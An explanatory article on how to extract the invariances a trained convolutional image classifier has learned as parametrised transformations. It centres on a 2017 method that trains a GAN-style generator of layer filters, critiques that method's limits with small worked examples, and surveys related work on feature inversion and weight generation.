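# Extracting the invariances a trained convolutional network has learned as explicit, parametrised transformations

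## What it means for a network to ignore a change in an image

A trained image classifier usually labels both a photograph of a cat and a slightly darker copy of it "cat", even if nobody wrote a rule to ignore brightness. An *invariance* of a network is a change to its input that leaves a chosen output the same, exactly or nearly. Extracting a network's invariances means finding such changes by studying the trained network, then writing them as transformations with adjustable parameters, just as "rotate by θ degrees" describes a whole family of rotations with one number.

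The research began with convolutional neural networks, which remain a cornerstone of computer vision alongside the newer vision transformer, according to Dive into Deep Learning's *Convolutional Neural Networks*.

### From pixels to a label

MNIST is a standard collection of handwritten digits, usually used as a first exercise. Each image is a grid of 28 × 28 grey pixels, so the network's input is 784 numbers. The small network in Engineering LibreTexts' *Introducing convolutional networks* first applies *filters*, each a 5 × 5 array of learned weights that slides over the image. At each position, the network multiplies the filter's 25 weights by the 25 pixels underneath, adds the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. The result is called an *activation*. A 5 × 5 filter fits into a 28 × 28 image in 24 × 24 positions, so each filter produces a 24 ×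 24 grid of activations. Because the weights are the same at every position, a filter that detects vertical edges does so anywhere in the image.

Three such filters give 3 × 24 × 24 = 1,728 activations. A *pooling* layer then keeps only the largest activation in each 2 × 2 block, which leaves 432. A last layer combines these into ten *class scores*, one for each digit, and the predicted label is the digit with the highest score. Deeper networks stack several convolutional layers, and the later filters slide over grids of activations from earlier layers. Training sets the weights, which then no longer change, and the aim is to find the invariances of this *fixed network*.

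Pooling creates some invariances by design. If a block holds the activations 7, 2, 1 and 0, the pooling layer outputs 7, and this output does not change as long as the other three activations stay below 7. Other invariances come from the learned weights, and we can show how with a filter much smaller than 5 × 5.

### An invariance in two pixels

Take a filter with the two weights (1, −1) and place it on neighbouring pixels with values (5, 3). Its response is 5 − 3 = 2. Now add the same amount t to both pixels. The response is (5 + t) − (3 + t), which is still 2, whatever t is. "Add t to both pixels" is therefore an explicit invariance of this filter with one parameter. It is also a simple case of a *parametrised transformation*, a family of changes to an image indexed by numbers that one can vary smoothly. (Real pixels have a smallest and a largest value, so in practice t has limits.)

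The *level set* of an output is the set of all inputs that produce it. For the output 2, the level set contains (5, 3), (2, 0), (10, 8) and every other pair whose first value exceeds its second by 2. These pairs form a straight line on a plane with one axis per pixel, and t measures how far along the line one has moved. In this small case the extraction is complete, because varying t reaches every input that gives the same output.

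Some changes alter the response predictably. Doubling both pixels doubles the response, and swapping them reverses its sign. This is called *equivariance*. Let f be the part of the network that computes the chosen output and T a change to the input. Then f is equivariant to T if f(T(x)) = T′(f(x)) for every input x, where T′ is one fixed change to the output. Invariance is the special case in which T′ leaves the output unchanged. Convolutional layers are equivariant to shifts because moving the image moves the grid of activations with it, apart from effects at the border.

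The transformations "add t" also form a *group*. A collection of transformations is a group if performing any two in succession gives a member of the collection (adding 2 and then 3 is adding 5), if one member changes nothing (adding 0), and if each member has a member that undoes it (adding −2 undoes adding 2). The formal definition also requires that the bracketing of three successive operations make no difference, which is always true of transformations. Rotations of the plane form a group too.

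A network can also ignore changes that alter a filter's response, because a nonlinear function follows the filter. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. The pixels (3, 5) give the response −2 and the pixels (0, 200) give −200, but after the ReLU both are 0, so no later layer that depends on this unit alone could distinguish them. The level set of the output 0 is therefore half of the plane rather than a line. It contains all the pairs whose first value is no larger than the second, and moving around in it takes two parameters.

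The invariances of even one unit therefore depend on the starting image. Raising the second pixel by any amount leaves the output unchanged if the image is (3, 5), but alters it if the image is (5, 3). Some changes that the unit ignores also cannot be undone. Setting both pixels to zero keeps the output of (3, 5) at 0, but this change has no inverse because it sends every pair to (0, 0). *Geometric Deep Learning* (2021), a general treatment of symmetry in neural networks, requires symmetries to be invertible, so by that definition a network's symmetries are only some of the changes it ignores.

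### Why there must be many, and how strong they are

Kilcher, Bécigneul and Hofmann (2017) point out in *Parametrizing Filters of a CNN with a GAN* that a function mapping a very large space of images to a small set of labels must be invariant to many transformations. For example, near almost any MNIST image, the ten class scores of a network made of filters, ReLUs and pooling are a linear function of the 784 pixels. Keeping all ten scores fixed puts ten linear conditions on the pixel changes, which leaves at least 774 independent directions in which a small enough change affects none of the scores.

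The count holds for any weights, including random ones, so it is no discovery that a classifier has invariances. Training determines which directions the network ignores, but the arithmetic does not guarantee that they look like thicker strokes or slanted digits, and many could look like faint static.

How much a network ignores also depends on which of its outputs must stay the same. The strictest standard requires all activations at a chosen layer to stay the same. The class scores then stay the same too, because the network computes them from those activations. A weaker standard requires only the same class scores and lets the activations differ. A still weaker one requires only the same predicted label, so the score for "seven" may fall from 0.9 to 0.6 as long as no other digit scores higher.

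The gap between the standards is large in practice. Hernández-García, König and Kietzmann, in *Learning robust visual representations using data augmentation invariance*, trained a network of nine convolutional layers on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. During training they randomly distorted the photographs' geometry and changed their brightness and contrast, but kept the labels the same. The network reached 91.5% accuracy on test images. They then measured how much altering an image changed the activations, relative to the difference between the activations of different images. By this measure no layer was more invariant than the raw pixels. Training with an added penalty on these changes made the activations much more invariant in every layer but the last, while accuracy hardly changed, at 92.2%. A network can evidently learn to label altered images well even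 though the alterations still affect its activations, so a claim that a network "is invariant" to something means little unless it specifies the output.

### Testing a list of named transformations

For years researchers studied invariance by choosing a transformation and then measuring the network's response to it. Goodfellow, Le and colleagues did this one unit at a time in *Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks* (2009). They set each unit's threshold so that its response exceeded it for about 1% of random inputs, and said that the unit "fired" above that threshold. They then found inputs that drove the unit close to its maximum, transformed them, and recorded how often the unit still fired. The invariance score is this rate divided by the rate for random inputs. A unit that fires for every transformed input scores about 100, and one that fires only as often as it does for random inputs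 scores 1.

The transformations came from synthetic stripes, which the experimenters could shift or turn by exact amounts, and from video at sixty frames a second. In the video, the transformed version of an image patch was the same patch up to five frames earlier or later. This included changes that are hard to write as a formula, such as an object turning in depth. In a two-layer convolutional network, the average score for shifted stripes rose from 68.7 in the first layer to 95.3 in the second, and the score for turning in depth rose from 10.7 to 19.3. Stacked autoencoders, which are networks trained to reproduce their own input, gained only modestly with depth. None of these networks had learned from labels, so the results describe general-purpose features and don't show what a classifier discards.

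In *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, Lenc and Vedaldi (2014) tested whether a simple correction inside a classifier could make up for a change to the image. They used AlexNet, a network trained to sort photographs into a thousand categories. The correction was an extra layer, fitted to data, that moved each activation to the position where the transformed image would put it and then mixed the channels (each channel is the grid of activations from one filter). Flipping photographs upside down raised AlexNet's error from 43% to 75%. A correction after the first convolutional layer brought the error back to 43%, and one after the fifth brought it to 51%. The early layers were therefore almost perfectly equivariant to a flip that was not in AlexNet's training data, and the later layers were less so.

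Lenc and Vedaldi also used the fitted layer to count invariances. They called a channel invariant if the correction could leave it unmixed with the others with little loss of accuracy. This is looser than the definition f(T(x)) = f(x), since activations may still move to different positions within the channel.

| Layer of AlexNet | Left–right flip | Rescaling | Upside-down flip | Quarter turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
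| 1 | 54% | 99% | 55% | 44% |
| 2 | 51% | 27% | 18% | 11% |
| 3 | 62% | 77% | 34% | 31% |
| 4 | 89% | 98% | 32% | 26% |
| 5 | 100% | 98% | 18% | 22% |

*Share of channels that Lenc and Vedaldi counted as invariant, rounded.*

Kilcher and colleagues cite both studies for the observation that convolutional networks learn more invariant features with depth. The table supports a narrower claim, because invariance to upside-down flips and quarter turns ends lower than it began. Invariance to left–right flips, which seldom change what a photograph shows, grows towards the later layers, and invariance to rescaling recovers after a dip. Consistent with this, Lin, Farrahi and Cai (2026), in *SEIS*, applied small rotations, shifts and rescalings to the inputs of ResNet-18, another photograph classifier, and found that an invariance score rose from about 0.11 in the early layers to 0.34 in the deepest.

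Testing more transformations gives a more detailed picture of what a network ignores. *Studying Invariances of Trained Convolutional Neural Networks* (Bunne, Rahmann and Wolf, 2018) applied shifts, rotations, stretches, zooms, blur, noise and several colour changes to images given to AlexNet and a ResNet, increasing each until the predicted label changed. The amount needed to change the label depended on both the class and the transformation. Most classes' scores fell under rotation, but an orange kept its score at every angle, as expected for a round object.

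Newer measurements require fewer assumptions. *Measuring Learned Equivariance* (Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters, 2026) presents a method in which experimenters still have to supply the transformation, but don't have to guess how the activations should change in response. It checks only whether the activations for the original images and those for the transformed images determine one another. One test case is a larger edge filter of the same kind as (1, −1). A half turn of the image reverses the sign of the filter's response. The method correctly gives this a perfect score of 1, whereas a method that assumes the output turns like the input would have reported a large error. For a quarter turn, the score is 0.195.

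That requirement is the weakness of every method of this kind, and better measurement does not remove it. If someone tests the two-pixel filter only with "double both pixels" and "swap them", the response changes both times and the filter looks sensitive to everything. The test misses the invariance "add t" because it is not on the list. One could guess the missing entry for two pixels, but a network can have hundreds of ignored directions around each image, different from one image to the next, and there is no reason to expect that the important ones have names like "rotation". Goodfellow and colleagues' videos widen the list, but somebody still chose what to film, and a high score on a film of a turning object does not give a formula for the change.

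Kilcher and colleagues saw the same limit in attempts to build invariances into networks, where practical work had mostly kept to shifts, rotations and other linear or affine changes (affine changes keep parallel lines parallel). More complicated transformations that preserve a label depend on the data, so they are hard to write down in advance. A trained network, though, has already adapted to the data. So in 2017 they started from the trained network instead of a list of transformations, and asked which invariances it had learned in training on a classification task and "how can we extract and parameterize them?"

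## Training a generator to produce a layer's filters

Kilcher and colleagues trained a second neural network, a *generator*, to turn a short list of numbers, the *latent code* z, into a complete set of filters for one layer of the fixed network. Training pushes the generator towards filters that could replace the originals without producing unusual activations. If it succeeds, every value of z gives a usable set of filters, and the filters change smoothly as z does. The method then translates filter changes into image changes, relying on the fact that changing a filter can have the same effect as changing the image it is applied to.

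### Two networks trained against each other

The training scheme comes from the *generative adversarial network*, or GAN, which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues introduced for image generation in *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014). A generator G turns random numbers z into an image. A second network, the *discriminator* D, receives either a real image or a generated one and estimates the probability that it is real. Training alternates between adjusting D to improve its estimates and adjusting G to raise D's estimates for generated images.

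Both networks work on the same quantity:

V(D, G) = average of log D(x) over real images x + average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over random z

Training D raises V, and training G lowers it. For a given G, the best possible D outputs p_real(x) / (p_real(x) + p_gen(x)), where p_real(x) and p_gen(x) are the probabilities of x among real and generated images. For example, it outputs 3/4 for an image that is three times as common among real images as among generated ones. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that if D is the best possible for each G, V is lowest exactly when the generated images have the same distribution as the real ones. D then outputs 1/2 for every image, and V equals −log 4.

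The proof assumes networks of unlimited capacity, so actual training may not achieve the proven result. It also concerns only the distribution as a whole and does not constrain which z produces which image. In one well-known failure, G produces nearly the same image for many values of z.

### Making the latent code matter

In an ordinary GAN, the numbers in z need not have any recognisable effect on the output. Chen, Duan and colleagues (2016), in *InfoGAN*, added a reward for outputs that reveal the code behind them. The reward is the *mutual information* between code and output, which is the amount by which knowing the output reduces uncertainty about the code:

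I(z; output) = H(z) − H(z | output)

H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A code that takes one of ten values with equal probability has an entropy of log 10, or about 2.30. If the output always determines the code's value, no uncertainty remains, so the mutual information is 2.30. If the output is the same whatever the code, the mutual information is zero.

Calculating this exactly requires the true probability of each code given an output, and for a neural network that is out of reach. Chen and colleagues instead train a third network, Q, to estimate the code from the output, and use the inequality

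average of log Q(z | output) + H(z) ≤ I(z; output)

The gap between the two sides is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and Q's estimates. This measure of mismatch is never negative, so the left side never exceeds the mutual information, and equals it when Q is perfect. Raising the left side makes Q more accurate and moves G towards outputs from which Q can recover the code.

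Chen and colleagues trained on MNIST without labels. With a ten-valued code, the bound quickly rose to about 2.30, the maximum. When they trained Q alongside an ordinary GAN without the reward, they found little mutual information. In a version with two additional continuous codes, the ten-valued code mostly selected the digit, one continuous code tilted it and the other changed its width.

### The 2017 algorithm

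Kilcher and colleagues kept all three networks, but their G outputs filters, and their D and Q receive activations. Here a(x) denotes the activations that an image x produces at the chosen layer ℓ with the original filters. The image's *activation profile*, a(x|z), consists of the activations it produces there when the layer uses the generated filters G(z). One round of training runs as follows.

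1. Draw a batch of m random latent codes, z₁ to zₘ, and m images from the data, x₁ to xₘ.
2. Use G to turn each code zᵢ into a complete set of filters G(zᵢ) for layer ℓ.
3. Pass each image through the fixed network up to layer ℓ − 1. At layer ℓ, apply the original filters to get a(xᵢ) and the generated filters to get a(xᵢ|zᵢ).
4. Give both kinds of activations to D, which estimates for each the probability that it came from the original filters. Give the generated kind to Q, which outputs an estimate of zᵢ.
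5. Adjust D, then G, then Q. The fixed network stays as it is.

The adjustment of D raises

(1/m) Σ [ log D(a(xᵢ)) + log(1 − D(a(xᵢ|zᵢ))) ].

The first term reaches its maximum, zero, when D outputs 1 for activations from the original filters, and the second is highest when D outputs 0 for activations from generated filters. This is V from the ordinary GAN, with activations in place of images.

The adjustment of G lowers

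(1/m) Σ [ log(1 − D(a(xᵢ|zᵢ))) + λ ‖zᵢ − Q(a(xᵢ|zᵢ))‖² ].

The first term falls as D's estimates for the generated activations rise, so it favours filters whose activations resemble the original ones. The second term is the squared distance between the latent code z and Q's estimate of it, so it falls as Q recovers z more accurately from the activations. The coefficient λ sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. G is never given correct filters to copy, but because a convolution is a sum of products, one can calculate how each activation depends on each filter weight, and from that how G should change.

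The last step adjusts Q to lower (λ/m) Σ ‖zᵢ − Q(a(xᵢ|zᵢ))‖², the same squared distance. This is equivalent to raising the InfoGAN bound if Q's estimate is a Gaussian (a bell curve) of fixed width centred on Q(a), because the logarithm of the probability it gives to z is then a constant minus a multiple of the squared distance. Kilcher and colleagues treat all of z as the code, whereas Chen and colleagues had left part of the random input as plain noise. As in InfoGAN, Q and D share every layer but the last.

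As printed, Algorithm 1 trains G with log(1 − D), which could slow training. Goodfellow and colleagues had warned that this function is almost flat when D confidently rejects generated samples, as it tends to do early on, and advised training G to raise log D instead. If D ends in the usual logistic function and outputs 0.01, the gradient that reaches G is 99 times larger with log D.

### Why the discriminator receives activations

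Kilcher and colleagues rejected an ordinary GAN with filters in place of images, where D would compare generated filters with the original ones, because a layer has too few filters. A layer with 64 filters would supply only 64 training examples, and since G produces all the layer's filters at once, there is only one complete set to learn from. A generator trained on so little would memorise the filters instead of finding the smooth family they might belong to. Activations are plentiful by comparison, because every image in the data supplies a new example.

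This solves the shortage of data but allows a trivial solution, in which G returns the original filters for every z. The generated activations are then identical to the original ones, so no discriminator can achieve an accuracy above 1/2, and the adversarial part of the loss is at its optimum. Such a generator would be useless because varying z would change nothing.

Q prevents G from producing the same filters for every z. If the filters never change, the activations contain no information about z, and Q can do no better than output the average code every time. For a code of d independent standard Gaussian numbers, the expected squared distance between Q's output and z is then d. If z affects the activations in a way Q can detect, Q can achieve a smaller distance, so training rewards G for varying the filters when λ is above zero.

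### How a change of filters can stand for a change of image

Suppose a patch of four pixels has 5 and 3 in the top row and 2 and 9 in the bottom row. The filter w has weights 1 and −1 in the top row and zeros below, so it subtracts the top right pixel from the top left one. Rotating the filter a quarter turn clockwise moves the 1 to the top right and the −1 to the bottom right, so the response to the patch is 3 − 9 = −6.

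Alternatively, leave the filter alone and turn the patch a quarter turn anticlockwise. Its top row is now 3 and 9, and the response is again 3 − 9 = −6. Both operations bring the same weights onto the same pixels. In general, if R is a rotation, R⁻¹ is the rotation back, and ⟨w, x⟩ is the sum of weights times pixels, then

⟨Rw, x⟩ = ⟨w, R⁻¹x⟩.

Anselmi, Leibo and colleagues (2013) built a theory of vision on this identity in *Unsupervised learning of invariant representations with low sample complexity*. A system that has stored every rotated version of a template can compare them with a new object seen only once and get the same results as if it had seen the object in every rotation. The stored templates already contain the rotation, so the system does not need to represent it explicitly.

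The identity holds for transformations that preserve such sums of products, including any rearrangement of pixels. Other linear changes follow a different rule. For example, doubling a filter has the same effect as doubling the image, not halving it.

Cohen and Welling (2016), in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, showed that rotating an image and then applying a filter gives the same grid of activations as applying the filter, rotated the opposite way, to the original image and then rotating the grid. Replacing a layer's filters with rotated ones therefore reproduces the activations for a rotated image only if the grid is rotated too, and later layers may be sensitive to the grid's orientation.

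An arbitrary change to a layer's filters may not correspond to any change in the image. For example, suppose a layer applies three filters, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), to two pixels. The first two responses are the pixels themselves and the third is their sum, so the image (5, 3) gives 5, 3 and 8. If only the third filter is changed, to (1, −1), the responses to the same image become 5, 3 and 2. No image could produce these responses with the original filters, because the third would have to be the sum of the first two, which is 8.

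Real layers are usually in this position. Two 5 × 5 filters applied to an MNIST image give 2 × 576 = 1,152 responses, before any nonlinear function, from only 784 pixels, so most possible grids of responses don't correspond to any image. In deeper layers, the filters act on earlier activations instead of pixels, and some image must also be able to produce those activations.

The adversarial term helps here because D could learn, in the example with three filters, that the third response is always the sum of the other two, and give a low estimate whenever it is not. If the match between generated and original activations were perfect, every activation profile a(x|z) would also be the activations a(x′) of some realistic image x′ under the original filters. Changing the filters would then be equivalent to replacing x with x′. Actual matches are approximate, so Kilcher and colleagues have to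 search for suitable images by gradient descent.

### Two limits of the training objective

Analysis of the losses shows two limits that Kilcher and colleagues do not discuss. The first is that even a perfect match would guarantee only that some x′ exists, not that it shows the same digit as x.

The discriminator D checks only the distribution of activations, because it scores each activation without the image that produced it. Suppose the data consist of the images (5, 3) and (3, 5) in equal numbers. The earlier two-pixel filter (1, −1) gives 2 for the first image and −2 for the second, and the filter (−1, 1) gives the reverse. With either filter, half of the responses are 2 and half are −2, so D cannot distinguish the filters. But if the fixed network used this response to separate the two images into classes, swapping the filters would make every label wrong.

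The same problem arose in research on translating one kind of image into another. Zhu, Park and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* that infinitely many mappings produce the same distribution of outputs. A network with enough capacity could pair inputs with outputs at random and still satisfy the adversarial loss.

In *Image-to-Image Translation with Conditional Adversarial Networks*, Isola, Zhu and colleagues (2016) tested how much it matters whether the discriminator sees the generator's input. They trained generators to produce photographs from maps that label each pixel of a street scene with a category, such as "road" or "car". They then measured the percentage of pixels that a recognition network put in the intended category, which was 80% for real photographs. A generator trained with a discriminator that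 received only the photograph scored 22% and produced almost the same picture for every map. The score was 57% when the discriminator also received the map. It was 64% when the discriminator received only the photograph but training added a penalty for differences from the true photograph.

The comparison is limited because a set of filters applies one fixed operation to all images, so it can't shuffle them as freely as a large image-to-image network can. Q also works against the kind of collapse that Isola and colleagues saw. The amount of mismatch in practice therefore has to be measured. The accuracy test in the 2017 paper does this only in part, because for that test Kilcher and colleagues retrained the layers after the generated one.

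Nothing in Algorithm 1 forces the extracted transformations to be irrelevant to the classification task, although the paper describes them that way. The losses don't use labels, class scores or any layer after ℓ. The task affects the transformations only through the fixed network's existing weights.

The layer's output has to change with z. If a(x|z) were the same for every z, the layer would be strictly invariant to the latent code, and its output would give Q no information about z. The Q term exists to prevent this. Whenever λ is above zero, the training objective therefore conflicts with the strictest standard for invariance, which is identical activations at the chosen layer. Later outputs of the network, such as the class scores or the predicted label, can still stay the same.

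Q also receives the activations without the image, so it can recover z only if different codes lead to recognisably different distributions of activations. Neither Q nor D could detect the swap between (1, −1) and (−1, 1). In a family that satisfies both networks, half of the codes might make every digit's activations resemble those of thin strokes, and the other half might make them resemble those of thick strokes. Together, the codes reproduce the original mixture, and Q can identify which half a code came from. This would be a useful result because stroke width does not affect the label.

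But suppose the data had equal numbers of 3s and 8s, and half of the codes gave every image the activations of an 8 while the other half gave every image those of a 3. The mixture of activations would again match the data, and Q could again tell which half the code came from. A single layer's filters may not be able to make this change, but if they could, the losses would be as low as for the change of stroke width. In InfoGAN, the ten-valued code mostly corresponded to the digit.

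The remedies from image translation would need some care here. Each batch already contains a(xᵢ) and a(xᵢ|zᵢ) for the same image, so a penalty on the difference between them would be easy to add, but it would pull G back towards the original filters, against the Q term. A penalty on changes in the class scores would fit the aim better, because it would let z change the activations at layer ℓ as long as the later layers were invariant to the change.

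The balance depends heavily on λ. If λ is zero, the generator can return the original filters every time. If it is very large, the generator is rewarded for leaving a trace of z even when this makes the activations unrealistic. The 2017 paper doesn't give the value of λ, the length of z (the number of parameters in the extracted family) or the generator's architecture, so anyone repeating the experiment would have to choose all three. For λ, Chen and colleagues found that 1 was sufficient for discrete codes and typically used less for continuous ones, which offers a starting point at best.

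### Other networks that generate weights

Many other networks generate weights, usually to obtain a working network rather than to study an existing one. In *HyperNetworks* (2016), Ha, Dai and Le trained a small network to output the weights of a larger one, partly to save parameters. The two networks learned the task together. On MNIST, the small network used 4,240 parameters and a code of four numbers to produce the 12,544 weights of one convolutional layer. Test accuracy was 99.24%, against 99.28% with ordinary training. The code is a compact description of one good set of filters, and nearby codes are not required to work too. Omidvar's *Associative Convolutional Layers* (2019) also generated filters from short codes to make networks smaller.

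*HyperGAN* (Ratzlaff and Fuxin, 2019) trains a generator to produce many different networks for the same task, because disagreement among them is a sign that an input is unfamiliar. The generator is trained on the classification error of these networks, so its loss uses the labels directly. The adversarial term is applied to internal codes because it was difficult to train a discriminator on the weights themselves, which are very numerous and lack the spatial structure of images. This difficulty is a second reason, besides the shortage of filters, to judge filters by their activations.

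Ratzlaff and Fuxin also describe a method by Henning and colleagues (2018) that is closer to the 2017 design. Its discriminator evaluates generated weights by their effect on data. But it receives each image with the label the generated network assigned, so it can penalise a wrong label for a particular image, which D in the 2017 method cannot do.

More recent generators learn from collections of trained networks and aim to supply good weights without the usual training. They often use diffusion models, which produce data by gradually removing noise. The memorisation that worried Kilcher and colleagues occurs even with much more data. Zeng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Modeling of Weights*, examined four such methods and found that they mostly reproduced the networks in their training sets or averaged between them. One method, HyperDiffusion, generates small networks that each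 encode a three-dimensional shape. Of its outputs, 94.4% lay within a distance of 10 of a training network, although the training networks were all at least 50 apart.

Generated networks have since become larger and better. *Position* (2026) reports that the RPG generator can produce up to 200 million weights in a single pass, and *DeepWeightFlow* (2026) generates networks that perform as well as those it learned from. In *Towards Autoregressive Neural Network Parameter Generation*, Soro, Andreis and colleagues (2026) generate weights piece by piece, as a language model generates text. Their networks for datasets outside the training collection initially perform close to chance, but after further training they outperform networks that started from random weights.

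These newer methods use a collection of networks to try to produce another that performs well, whereas Kilcher and colleagues take a single network and look for changes to an image that do not affect it. No later work appears to have built directly on their method, although such a paper could be easy to miss.

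## From a change of filters to a change of image

The generated filters are hard to interpret on their own, especially in a deep layer. Kilcher and colleagues therefore examine what a change of filters means for an image. They replace one set of generated filters with another, which alters the layer's activations, and then look for an altered image that restores the original activations.

### Matching activation profiles

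The procedure has four steps.

1. Choose an image x and a latent code z, and record the activation profile a(x|z).
2. Pick two of the numbers in z at random and vary them in small steps, up to a distance ξ either way, while the other numbers stay the same. This gives a two-dimensional grid of codes zₖ.
3. For each zₖ, generate the filters G(zₖ) and search for an image x′ₖ whose profile under these filters equals the recorded one.
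4. Lay out the images in the same grid as their codes.

The search in the third step looks for

x′ₖ = argmin over x′ of ‖a(x′|zₖ) − a(x|z)‖² + Ψ(x′),

where "argmin" means the image x′ that makes the expression smallest. The first term is the squared distance between the two profiles. The second, Ψ, is an *image prior*, a penalty that is low for natural-looking images and high for others. Gradient descent starts from x itself, calculates how each pixel affects the total, changes all the pixels slightly to lower it, and repeats. Kilcher and colleagues start from x so that the result is likely to lie close to it, which would make x′ₖ a small transformation of x. They expected a successful extraction to show smooth, sensible changes along both axes of the grid. The paper gives neither ξ nor the weight of the prior.

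### An example with two pixels

Suppose the layer has a single filter, (cos z, sin z), and the image is x = (3, 4). At z = 0 the filter is (1, 0) and the response is 3, which serves as the activation profile. At z = 0.1 the filter is about (0.995, 0.100) and the response is 3.38. The search has to change the pixels until the response is 3 again.

Every image on the line 0.995x₁ + 0.100x₂ = 3 is a solution. Without a prior, gradient descent always moves the pixels in the direction of the filter, because the response changes fastest that way. It therefore goes from x straight to the nearest point on the line, about (2.62, 3.96).

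Rotating x by 0.1 radians, the angle by which the filter turned, gives about (2.59, 4.28). The response to this image is also 3, since rotating the filter and the image together leaves the response unchanged. This is the right answer if the aim is to discover that the family of filters consists of rotations, but the search does not return it. For a small angle z, the rotation changes the first pixel by about −4z and the second by about 3z. The search recovers the first change but misses the second, to which the filter hardly responds.

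The prior can lead to yet another answer. Suppose Ψ is a small multiple of (x₂ − x₁)², which penalises differences between neighbouring pixels. The image (2.74, 2.74) has a response of 3 and no penalty, so it is the minimum of the whole expression however small the multiple is. With a very small multiple, the descent quickly gets close to (2.62, 3.96) and then moves slowly along the line towards (2.74, 2.74), so the result depends on when it stops. Even at the centre of the grid, where zₖ = z and x is already a perfect match, the prior would gradually turn (3, 4) into (3, 3). Comparing x with the image found at the centre would show how much of the visible change is due to the prior alone.

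A real layer has far more activations, so fewer images match the profile, but ReLUs and pooling increase the number again. When no image reproduces the profile exactly, the search returns one that matches it approximately.

### A match does not prove an invariance

Suppose the fixed network's original filter is (1, 0), the one at z = 0. Its response is 3 to x but 2.62 to the search's answer, (2.62, 3.96), so it is not invariant to the change. It would be invariant to a change that left the first pixel alone, such as going from (3, 4) to (3, 5). The search moved the image almost exactly in the direction to which the original filter is most sensitive.

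This holds beyond the example. In any layer, the first step of the descent (again without a prior) has no component in directions that do not affect the layer's output under the new filters, because changes in those directions do not improve the match. The changes that such a search finds will generally alter the layer's output, so they are invariances of the network only if later layers discard them.

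The later layers may or may not do so. If the next layer's output depends only on whether the response exceeds 2, then 3 and 2.62 lead to the same result and the change is an invariance of the network's output, but with a threshold of 2.8 it is not. The formula cannot distinguish these cases because it compares only the two profiles at layer ℓ. Passing x′ₖ through the unaltered network and comparing its class scores with those of x would test this directly and require little computation.

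### Where the search came from

Kilcher and colleagues took their image prior from *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2014), which had developed a similar search for another purpose. Its method, *feature inversion*, reconstructs an image from a photograph's activations at some layer. It minimises the distance between the activations of a candidate image and those of the photograph, plus a prior. The filters stay the same throughout, so the photograph is already a perfect match and starting from it would be pointless. Mahendran and Vedaldi therefore started from random noise.

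Their prior has two parts. The first sums the sixth powers of the pixel values after subtracting the average image, which keeps the values within a normal range. The second, *total variation*, penalises differences between neighbouring pixels. Standard total variation left isolated spikes in the reconstructions. Squaring the differences removed the spikes but blurred the edges.

The reconstructions were never meant to be unique. From the thousand numbers in the last layer of a copy of AlexNet, Mahendran and Vedaldi produced several different images of the same scene, all practically equivalent for the network. In reconstructions of a flamingo from the deepest layers, parts of the bird appeared several times, in different positions and sizes. (Researchers call different images that a system cannot tell apart *metamers*.)

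The experiment also showed how much the prior contributes. Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted 100 photographs and divided the remaining error by the average distance between the activations of different photographs. At the last layer, this error was 8.5% with a strong total-variation penalty and 5.3% with a hundredth of that penalty. With a much weaker penalty, the activations still matched very closely, but the images barely resembled anything natural. The network evidently responds to many unnatural images much as it does to the photograph, and the prior excludes them. The method therefore misses some of the network's invariances, which may be an advantage for someone who wants only those that matter for photographs.

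Later work uses much stronger priors. *Beyond Hierarchical Alignment* (2026), a paper on recovering what people saw from recordings of their brain activity, applies three priors to the same features. The weakest method adjusts the pixels directly. The next adjusts the weights of an untrained convolutional network that outputs the image, so only the network's structure limits what can appear. The strongest steers a diffusion model, an image generator already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

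Shu (2026), in *From Preimage Search To Source-Grounded Feature Inversion*, objects to the whole approach because a matching condition defines a set of images, and the starting point, the prior and the path of the search determine which one is returned. Shu's alternative avoids this selection by working backwards from the activations in a single pass, using the network's local behaviour at the original image. That suits finding out what a feature responded to in a particular photograph. For extracting invariances, however, the set itself is of interest, and a method that returns one member, however well chosen, loses most of the information.

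### Sampling the missing information

A trained decoder can replace the search. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained a network to turn activations back into images. It recovered colours and rough contours even from the predicted class probabilities. Such a decoder is fast but returns only one image for each set of activations. If it is trained to minimise squared pixel error, its best output is the average of the images that could have produced those activations. Suppose the filter is (1, 0) and the data contain the two-pixel images (3, 4) and (3, 10) equally often. Given the response 3, the decoder's best output is (3, 7), which never occurs in the data.

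Rombach, Esser and Ommer (2020), in *Making Sense of CNNs*, avoid the averaging by encoding the missing information separately, as v. They first train an autoencoder that compresses an image into a short code (128 numbers for faces and animals) and reconstructs the image from it. This code contains both what the fixed network's representation retains and what it loses. To separate the two, a second network converts the code into v, with the representation as a side input. This network is invertible, meaning it can run in either direction without losing information. Training pushes v towards a standard Gaussian distribution whatever the representation is, so that v contains only what the representation lacks.

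With the filter (1, 0), the representation is the first pixel. Suppose that among images whose first pixel is 3, the second pixel has a Gaussian distribution with mean 4 and standard deviation 2. Then v = (x₂ − 4)/2 has a standard Gaussian distribution. Keeping the response at 3 and setting v to −1, 0 and 1 gives the images (3, 2), (3, 4) and (3, 6). The image (3, 40) also gives a response of exactly 3, but it corresponds to v = 18, which random sampling will practically never produce.

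The representation thus stays fixed while v varies, and the autoencoder supplies the images. One can also calculate v for a given photograph, change v slightly and decode the result. This is a parametrised transformation that leaves the representation unchanged if the decoder is accurate. The 2017 search does not guarantee this. However, the method covers only variation that is common in the autoencoder's training data. Rombach and colleagues deliberately exclude unnatural images, so their samples would not include the strange matches that Mahendran and Vedaldi found.

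The exclusion produced much better images. Rombach and colleagues compared their images with those of a later single-answer decoder by Dosovitskiy and Brox, using the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones. For AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer the two methods were close, at 23.6 and 25.2. For its final output, where most of the detail is gone, the distance was 27.4 with sampling and 352.6 without. The distance measures only realism, not whether the images still have the right representation.

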